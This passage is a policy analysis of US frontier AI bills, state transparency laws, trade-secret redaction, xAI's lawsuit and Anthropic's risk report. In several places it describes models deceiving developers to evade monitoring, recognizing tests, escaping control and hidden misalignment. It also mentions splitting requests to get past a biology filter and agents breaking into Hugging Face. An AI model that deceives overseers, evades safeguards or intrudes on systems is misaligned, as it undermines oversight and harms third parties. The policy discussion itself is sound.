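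The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. Eighteen months before the draft appeared, Anthropic's newest model was Claude Opus 4. Regulators would therefore have to write standards for models that are likely to change greatly before the standards apply.

The FRONTIER Act relies more on outside assessors. This description follows the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The revised version still uses independent verifiers and gives the government power to block a model, but it no longer overrides stronger state laws.

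The July text has no waiting period before release. A developer must publish a report on its model no later than the day of deployment. The largest developers must also hire a licensed verifier to assess their safety practices and the risks from internal use at least every six months. The verifier must judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A very useful model could therefore pass despite a considerable risk.

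If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, first with a provisional order and then with a final one. Suppose that the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1:

- The developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing.
- If it asks on the last day, the department must decide by April 10.
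- The provisional order lapses by April 15 at the latest, so the Secretary needs a final order by then to keep the model suspended.
- A final order issued on April 15 lasts until July 14. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time but must make a new finding based on the current facts.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and must give the developer all the information behind it. A federal court in Washington can review a final order but can overturn it only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Before then, courts can hear only constitutional claims. The June controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill Anthropic might have seen the government's evidence but would probably not have had a judge review it.

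The July text would also have made these orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have ruled out another improvised use of export law on those grounds. Officials could still have tried to avoid the limit by citing a less extreme reason, such as ordinary national security concerns.

The bill differs considerably from its predecessor, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a draft in June. That draft included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* by FPF, a technology policy think tank. LawAI, a legal research group, opposed the draft but said a similar bill with narrower limits on states and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. *Congress moves at tech pace*,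 a commentary on the July text, still called the bill "a visibility bill at heart" but said it now came with "a big stick".

### A block only through a court

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a court would decide whether to block a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the terms Politico published. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department could then ask a court to block the model, as Neely (2026) explains in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*.

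The government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. This route could be quick, because a court can issue a temporary order within days. The bigger difficulty is proving that harm is imminent before anyone has used the model, since a test showing that it can break into hospital networks doesn't prove that somebody is about to use it for that.

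The FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent risk, but it lets the Secretary suspend a model first and defend the decision afterward. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's version could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised to revise the draft after a backlash from safety advocates.

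| Proposal | Who evaluates | If the government does nothing | Who must make the case | How a block ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The model stays off the market | The developer | The developer gets approval |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department, with outside testers where feasible | Release, if the developer is complying | The developer must show cooperation, not safety | The developer complies |
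| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the company | Release, if the model meets the standards | The developer on the standards, the Secretary on a block | The sponsors promise due process |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Licensed verifiers | Release | The Secretary | It lapses after 45 or 90 days unless renewed, or a court overturns it |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Release | The government, before a judge | The court lifts it or an appeal succeeds |

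The bills also have to define which models they cover. The July FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 10²⁶ operations, and counts computing power used for later modifications toward it. The regulator may raise the threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train an equally dangerous model with a third of the computing power, the law might not cover that model. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

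Under the July FRONTIER Act, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier. This would spare new companies a heavy expense, but a small company with a dangerous model would have no outside verifier to alert the Secretary.

### When a review is worth the delay

A review before release costs money because it delays useful models. It pays when

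detection rate × chance of disaster × loss > cost of delay

Suppose that a new model has a 0.5% chance of causing a $200 billion loss, and that a review delays it at a cost of $300 million. The expected loss without a review is

0.5% × $200 billion = $1 billion

A review that delays release at a cost of $300 million breaks even if it catches 30% of dangerous models. Catching half would prevent $500 million of harm on average, and catching a fifth would prevent only $200 million.

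This leaves out false alarms. A reviewer will sometimes block a harmless model, and the developer may then lose months of sales while it proves the reviewer wrong. Since 99.5% of models in this example are harmless, even a low error rate affects many of them. The table shows the net benefit per model of the review that catches half of the dangerous ones, assuming each mistaken block costs another $2 billion.

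| Share of harmless models wrongly blocked | Cost of false alarms per model | Net benefit of the review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $200 million |
| 5% | about $100 million | about $100 million |
| 10% | about $199 million | about $1 million |
| 20% | about $398 million | a loss of about $198 million |

With a 5% error rate, the review is still worthwhile but would be hard to defend in public. Among 1,000 models, it would catch two or three of the five dangerous ones and wrongly block about 50 others. Nobody would see the disasters it prevented, but dozens of companies would have good reason to complain about their losses.

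The result also depends heavily on the chance of disaster, which nobody can measure well. If that chance were 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the same review would prevent only $50 million of expected losses and would cost more than it saved, even without false alarms. Requiring approval therefore makes most sense for the few models that are unusually likely to be dangerous. Early test results would identify these models better than computing power alone, but using them could give developers an incentive to test less thoroughly.

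### Why developers may review too little

In the example, the developer pays for the delay, while other people bear most of the loss. If the developer expects to bear a tenth of the loss, the better review costs it $300 million and saves it only $50 million, so it would skip a review that benefits society. This is probably the best argument for outside approval, because it applies even if the developer's managers are honest and have estimated the risk correctly.

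Developers also have an interest in how people interpret the evidence. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups urged Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards and to require independent evaluations. The revised FRONTIER Act would not meet their demands because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Private evaluators do not fully remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic's draft lets developers pay them, as long as the payment does not depend on the results. But a strict evaluator may worry that the developer will hire someone else next time. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' securities. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning evaluators to developers and charging developers a fee.

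The other main argument for requiring approval by law is that every company would face the same rule. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, supports placing independent monitors inside AI companies and wants legislation that would require all of them to have monitors. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause because competitors could continue while it paused. If American competitors also had to wait for approval, a careful company would lose much less by waiting.

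### Weak tests, slow agencies and political pressure

An approval is only as reliable as the tests it is based on. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, argues that testers still cannot tell when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. It supports licensing private verifiers, partly because this would attract money and talent to the problem. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted by Biometric Update, considers testing before release important but insufficient, and also wants developers to report harmful incidents after release.

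Poor tests are also a problem for companies, which must make the same release decision with the same science. In the worked example, an imperfect review is worthwhile if it catches more than 30% of dangerous models and raises few false alarms. The greater danger is that official approval makes customers and the developer less careful. An approval that covered only the tested uses and expired after a few months would reduce this risk.

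Agencies can also be slow, or become too close to the companies they oversee. Evaluators who work inside a company for years, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would see problems early but might come to share the company's outlook or hope for a job there. Rotating them between companies would help. The July FRONTIER Act would take away a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But the act would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits, so a careless verifier would risk little beyond its license.

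Political abuse is harder to prevent. An official who can withhold approval can punish a company by doing nothing, and the company may never learn the real reason. Congress could make such abuse harder by requiring officials to give reasons and by providing a quick appeal. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must notify Congress within three days of issuing an order and publish final orders with any necessary redactions. These duties would leave evidence for a court or a later Congress, though they would not stop a determined administration. Leaving the decision to courts alone would protect better against abuse but make it harder to stop a dangerous model when the evidence is incomplete.

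Opponents also fear that American companies would fall behind foreign ones. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress reflected both concern about extreme risks and a wish to keep the country's advantage over its adversaries without shutting out new companies. The effect of a review would depend on its length and on what the developer may do in the meantime. Closed models lead open-weight ones by only a few months in cybersecurity, so a 30-day review would shorten that lead among the models customers can buy, though the developer could keep working on its next model. A rule that also delayed internal use would slow research and could reduce the lead further. If a foreign company had already published a model's weights, an American approval law could restrict commercial services that use the model in the United States but would do little else about it.

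### What China's registration checks

China already requires clearance for many AI services. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, a public chatbot cannot launch until the regulator accepts the filing. Baidu introduced its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until August 31, after getting clearance.

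Under a 2024 technical standard, providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from content that threatens the socialist system to discrimination and intellectual property violations. At least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should. The 5% limit prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing everything.

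These tests check what a chatbot tells Chinese users. They do not measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack on its own, help a novice make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. The measures also exempt systems that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public, so they do not require clearance for internal use. They regulate services rather than the publication of weights, and were already in force when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

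China's experience weakens the claim that requiring approval before release must cripple an industry. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models. But checking a chatbot's answers is much easier than finding out whether a model could cause a catastrophe, so an American review might take longer. China's rules also partly support the fear of political abuse, since many of the test questions are about politics. An American law could limit this danger by listing the harms that justify refusing approval and excluding lawful speech from them.

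### Liability after harm

The main alternative to approval is to make developers pay for the harm their models cause. Liability does not delay harmless models or require an agency to predict which ones are dangerous. It also gives developers a reason to use what they know about their own models, which is usually more than a regulator knows. The SAFE AI Act includes liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a separate draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a government power to block models.

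In the worked example, a developer that had to pay for the entire $200 billion loss would choose the better review without any order from the government. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. If it had $50 billion, the review would save it only

0.5 × 0.5% × $50 billion = $125 million

which is still less than the $300 million cost of delay. Compulsory insurance could cover part of the gap, although insurers may be unwilling to cover losses this large. Victims would also have to prove that the model caused the harm, which could be difficult if an attacker had used several models or an altered copy of an open-weight one.

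Liability should therefore work best for harms that a developer can afford to compensate and a court can trace, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems. It is far less effective for a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, where the loss could exceed the developer's assets and money could not undo most of the damage. The case for approval before release is strongest for models that could cause harm on that scale.

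## California and New York: publication duties and trade secrets

Congress has not passed any of these proposals, but some states have passed their own laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish their safety policies, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. Neither law requires a developer to get approval before release.

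Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original text with one closely modeled on California's law, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act has no such ban.

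### Which developers and risks the laws cover

Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later modifications. Some duties apply to every developer of such a model, but most apply only to large developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A new company that trained a very capable model with investors' money would therefore be exempt from most of the duties.

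The laws are concerned with catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
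- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition of a cyberattack leaves a gap, because a criminal who directed a model closely throughout an attack would arguably be overseeing it.

The definition also excludes information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer can therefore argue that its model only repeats what is in a textbook, but it cannot use this exclusion to make the usual marginal-risk argument that a rival's model already gives the same help.

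### What companies must publish and report

The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover how the company reviews its test results and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

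The state does not set any thresholds, but a company breaks the law if it violates its own framework, which makes some voluntary promises enforceable. A company can withdraw a promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It can also keep its more ambitious promises in a different document. Anthropic and OpenAI both have legal compliance frameworks separate from their better-known safety policies, and it is unclear whether California could enforce a promise that appears only in a safety policy. But both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever a company makes them, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

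Developers must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, no later than the day of release. Smaller developers need to report only basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card can serve as the report. Because a company can publish on the day of release, outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

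The state receives some information that the public does not. Large developers must send it a confidential summary of their assessments of the risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments made them confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Another earlier version, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

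Companies must also report critical safety incidents. Theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, and loss of control counts only if it results in death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so deception was probably the only category that could have covered the break-in.

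The two laws differ mainly in how they are administered, as a comparison with the text from the New York State Senate shows.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened |
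| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Not in this act |
| Power to add publication duties | Only the legislature | The new office can consider them |

New York also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Like a license, the statement is a condition of operating, but it only has to list names, addresses, owners and contacts, and does not cover the model's safety.

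Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, while the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is at least 3%. The threat to a company's reputation probably matters more than the fine.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York, like California, dropped outside audits from its final law. But the Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, that requires independent audits of large developers, according to FPF.

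### How a company redacts a document

The California and New York laws have almost identical rules on redaction. A company that wants to remove something from a document it must publish takes three steps:

1. It identifies a permitted reason. It may remove only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law.
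2. In the published version, it describes the character of what it removed and gives the justification, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.
3. It keeps the removed information for five years.

Suppose testers got past a model's biology filter by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts, and the company then fixed the filter with a new training method. The company could remove the testers' prompts from its report to protect public safety, and the details of the method to protect a trade secret. It would have to mark each removal and explain it, for example by writing "wording of a successful attack, removed for public safety". Under the companies' voluntary policies, readers often could not tell whether something had been removed for public safety or to protect a trade secret.

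California's rule lets a company remove a genuine trade secret from what it publishes, even if the secret is important for judging the model's safety. Unlike the Seoul commitments and the first draft of the EU Code, it does not weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the public's interest in knowing.

A bigger weakness is that the laws mostly require summaries. A company that leaves an awkward detail out of its summary has not redacted anything, so it doesn't have to explain the omission or retain the detail. The ban on misleading statements limits this, but a short summary can be uninformative without being misleading.

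The redaction rule may also protect companies too little in one respect. Martinez (2025) notes that it covers only published documents, while developers often hold information from business partners under confidentiality agreements. A company might have to choose between breaking such an agreement and leaving the partner's information out of a confidential filing. This conflict should be rare, because the filings on internal use are only summaries and many confidentiality agreements allow disclosures required by law.

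### Who can check a trade-secret claim

Officials do not check redactions before publication, and the company does not have to send the state the full version. The European AI Office, by contrast, receives a model report with almost nothing removed.

California's attorney general could sue if a company removed so much that its report no longer met the law. The state could then presumably obtain the full text as evidence, and a court would decide whether the information was a trade secret. But the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect the company had abused the rule, and the published version may not provide one.

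SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and a company cannot use a contract to stop them from reporting. The protection covers a fairly small group, and late amendments removed contractors from it.

New York's office can also adopt rules to carry out the act, and may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks. If it required unredacted copies, it could compare them with the published ones. The first federal draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have given this job to licensed auditors. According to FPF, the auditors would have seen unredacted material, though developers could have imposed reasonable security measures. Using auditors seems better, because they can test a trade-secret claim without making the secret public or waiting for a lawsuit.

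### What to publish and what to file in confidence

*xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) explains that a company has a stronger claim to secrecy for specific instructions than for general facts. A rival can copy a recipe but gains much less from learning that one exists. Similarly, an attacker gains more from the exact wording of a jailbreak than from learning that testers found one.

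The table applies this idea to six kinds of information. The ratings are rough estimates of how useful each would be to the public, a regulator, an attacker and a rival company.

| Information | Public | Regulator | Attacker | Rival | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | High | High | Low | Low | Public |
| Test methods | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Outline in public, exact tasks in confidence |
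| Safeguard failure rates | High | High | Medium | Low | Overall rates in public, unfixed weak points in confidence |
| Filter design | Low | High | High | High | Mostly in confidence |
| Training compute | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Range in public, exact figure in confidence |
| Reasons for release | High | High | Low | Low | Public |

**Test scores** are the easiest to classify. Companies already advertise their models' scores on other tests, and a score on a test of dangerous skills gives attackers little help. It might show attackers which model to try, but they can also compare models by using the models themselves.

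**Test methods** are a harder case because scores mean little without them. Someone who compared only the results of OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 trials of biological risk, for example, could easily draw the wrong conclusion, since only Anthropic fully removed its model's safeguards. Publishing the exact tasks could reveal dangerous information or spoil the test, but a company can withhold them and still publish the number of participants, the tools they had and the pass mark.

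**Safeguard failure rates** are more disputed. Suppose a filter misses 2% of dangerous requests overall but 30% of those in one rarely used language. Customers can use the 2% figure to compare products, and a persistent attacker could estimate it anyway. But attackers would learn from the 30% figure which language to use. The company should report that figure to the regulator immediately and publish it after fixing the problem, much as security researchers do with software flaws. If the company cannot fix the problem, deciding whether to publish is harder, because the public also has an interest in knowing that the filter is unreliable.

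The case for secrecy is strongest for **filter design**, because someone who knows which examples an AI filter was trained on can look for requests it is likely to miss. Some security experts would object that a good system should remain secure even if attackers know how it works. That principle is sound for encryption, where the user can keep a key secret, but an AI filter has no such key. Developers should still publish a general description, such as whether a second model checks the answers, and could let vetted researchers examine the rest.

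Neither law requires a company to publish a model's training compute in its report, which is strange because that figure determines whether the law applies to the model. Companies can argue that it reveals their costs and how efficient their methods are. If two models perform equally well and one needed a third of the computing power, rivals learn that a better method exists, but not what it is. The total is therefore a much weaker trade secret than the method itself. Publishing a range would let outsiders check whether the law applies while revealing less to rivals.

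**Reasons for release** are the most important information the two laws leave out. Developers must publish their assessment results and the steps they took, but neither law expressly requires them to explain why they considered the remaining risk acceptable. A reader might learn that a model could help a novice make a weapon and that the company added filters, but not why the company thought the filters were good enough. The EU Code requires this explanation in the report to the AI Office. Most of the explanation would be of little use to an attacker or a rival, and the company could remove any commercial plans before publication.

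### xAI's lawsuit over training data

Since January 1, 2026, a separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary covers 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work. The law applies to systems released since January 2022. It has no exemption for trade secrets, so it tests the trade-secret objection more directly than SB 53 does.

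Elon Musk's company xAI sued on December 29, 2025. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company made three constitutional claims:

- **Taking of property.** The government must pay compensation when it takes private property, and the Supreme Court decided in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. xAI argued that publication would destroy the value of its secrets.
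- **Compelled speech.** xAI argued that California was violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak.
- **Vagueness.** The law does not define terms such as "dataset", and xAI argued that it could not tell how much detail the state wanted.

The day after suing, xAI published a short summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries too, which weakens the claim that any such summary must disclose valuable information.

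On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the order in detail. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified its own. The company had argued that differences between developers' datasets were commercially important, but it had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

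Describing a trade secret in a public court filing would destroy its secrecy. But courts can let companies file such evidence under seal, so xAI may still be able to make a more specific case.

The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people decide which AI system to use. The state therefore had to meet only an intermediate standard, under which a disclosure rule must directly serve a substantial public interest without going further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but a court will suspend a law only if the company challenging it shows that it is likely to win. He also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

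xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on November 18. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the company argues that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals which data to collect. California replies that xAI still has not identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains in force. Its ruling will decide only whether to suspend the law for now, because the lower court has paused the rest of the case.

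### What the case means for safety information

The trade-secret argument should be much weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Hattingh argues that this is because both laws exempt trade secrets and the public has a more obvious interest in preventing mass deaths than in knowing where training data came from. LawAI also notes that whether the government has taken a trade secret depends on what its owner could reasonably expect when developing the information. AB 2013 covers models released before it existed, whereas a developer preparing a model for release in 2027 knows that it will have to publish a safety report.

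A drawback of the exemption is that SB 53 lets a company redact information simply by asserting that it is a trade secret. The company has to prove the claim only if the attorney general challenges it. In court, xAI had to show that the same kind of information was a trade secret, and it failed because its claim was not specific enough.

The free-speech argument is a greater threat because it does not depend on the information being secret. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. A broad ruling applying that standard could endanger the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Preventing a catastrophe is surely a compelling interest, but a company could argue that the state does not need to require publication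 because a confidential report to the state would serve that interest just as well.

Bernal's reasoning might also protect safety reports less well than summaries of training data. He relied on the information being useful to customers, but a report on catastrophic risk is largely for people who may never use the model.

A recent case on climate reporting suggests where the Ninth Circuit might draw a line. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let California require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. If the judges treated AI similarly, the state might find it easier to demand a company's test scores than its opinion about the chance of a catastrophe. This is speculative, because the two sets of rules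 differ in many ways.

The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports AB 2013, arguing that large technology companies control too much of what the public knows about their systems. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that also backs California, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low" but that the consequences could be severe.

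### What companies disclosed voluntarily

Before these laws, a company could publish its safety results late without legal penalty. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a model card until April 16. Google said the delay was because the release was experimental. The company had signed the Seoul commitments, which included promises of openness but no deadline for such a report.

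Under SB 53, a report on a comparable model above the compute threshold would be due by the day of release. The law makes an exception if outsiders receive the model mainly to help develop or evaluate it. A company could try to claim this exception for an "experimental" version, but the claim would be hard to defend if anyone could use the product.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures voluntary disclosure more broadly. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each kind of information a company discloses adequately. The indicators cover how the company built its model, what the model can do and how people use it. The third edition, published in December 2025, scored 13 companies.

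| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| xAI | 14 |
| Average of all 13 companies | 41 |

The average had been 58 a year earlier. Some of the fall may reflect changes in the indicators and in the companies covered, so it does not prove that every company became more secretive. The index measures how much a company discloses, not how safe its models are. IBM's high score shows that a company can publish far more than the leading developers and stay in business, although IBM has less to lose because it does not compete at the frontier.

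Companies were especially secretive about training data, training compute and how people use their models. SB 53 requires them to disclose little about any of these. AB 2013 does cover training data, which is one reason the xAI case matters for more than trade secrets.

### An early dispute over SB 53

Fortune reported that in February 2026 the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions, and that the company had not put them in place.

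OpenAI said it had complied with the law. In its view, the framework required those safeguards only if a model with High cyber capability could also work on its own for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The dispute shows a problem with enforcing rules that companies write for themselves. The attorney general can enforce a precise promise more easily than a vague one, so a company that wants to avoid a penalty has a reason to keep its framework vague. New York's requirement that companies describe their methods "in detail" could help, especially if the new office issues rules specifying how much detail a threshold needs.

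## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic explains in its risk reports why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, which neither California nor New York expressly requires. It lets some outsiders read a fuller version of the reports than the public gets. On October 20, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of one part of the August report. METR agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low, but did not agree that Anthropic's evidence was good enough to justify confidence in that conclusion.

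### What a risk report contains

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the commitment to pause, introduced the risk reports. Each covers all of Anthropic's public models, plus any internal model that poses significantly more risk. Anthropic has to describe the threats it considered, its test results and other evidence, and how well its safeguards work. It also has to assess the absolute risk that remains from each threat and explain whether the benefits justify it.

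The company must also look back at the period since its previous report, which it cannot do in a system card published at release. It must disclose any safeguard it changed or let lapse and say how this affected the level of risk. It must also say whether any decisions to start using a risky model internally between reports still seem reasonable.

Anthropic's experts write the report, and other employees check it for gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually receive the report only after this decision.

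Anthropic says it will keep redactions to a minimum. The reasons it may remove text "include but are not limited to" meeting legal obligations, protecting intellectual property, protecting the public and preserving someone's privacy. California's law, by contrast, allows redactions only for the reasons it lists. Many Anthropic employees receive the unredacted report and can object if the public version leaves out too much.

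### When Anthropic must have a report reviewed

An outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and the public version is "significantly redacted". A version is significantly redacted if someone who read only that text could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with the report's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can decide that this is the case.

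In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the trust some influence over this process. The trust can now request a review, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings, according to Anthropic. It could therefore ask for a review that the policy does not require. Management could perhaps refuse, but the trust elects company directors.

Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. They also need a reason to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and their managers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also cannot be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there.

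The reviewers receive the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the evidence and reasoning, whether the redactions are justified, and whether the redactions affect any disagreement they have with the company. They may not disclose confidential information, such as a model's size or cost, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

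Such a review would provide the routine check on redactions that the state laws lack. But the policy did not require the October review, because Anthropic had not classified any of its models as highly capable.

### The argument METR examined

The August report was Anthropic's second and ran to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists published the day after the report, noted that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The concern is that a model with the wrong goals could use its access inside an AI company to cause a disaster later, for example by interfering with the training of its successor or with the evidence about its own safety.

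Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case into eight claims, mainly about Mythos 5 and another model it calls Model 2. Several describe the models themselves. Anthropic thinks the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that the misalignment it already knows about would do little harm. It considers a severe hidden fault that affects a model's behavior everywhere to be very unlikely. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, how it trained these models and the results of its alignment tests.

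Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably keep known faults, and hidden ones that appear only in certain situations, from causing a catastrophe. It considers the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to contain a hidden fault that affects everything a model does. The company also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as they grow.

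A simplified version of the argument multiplies three probabilities:

risk = chance of a dangerous hidden fault × chance that the model is capable enough to act on it × chance that safeguards fail

Suppose the chance of a dangerous fault is 5%. The table shows the risk for different values of the other two. All these numbers are invented.

| Chance that the model is capable enough | Safeguards fail 20% of the time | Safeguards fail 50% of the time |
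|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1.25% |

The risk stays small, even with poor safeguards, if the model is probably not capable enough. If a later model probably is, the risk becomes 25 times as high, and poor safeguards could add most of a percentage point to it.

### What METR concluded

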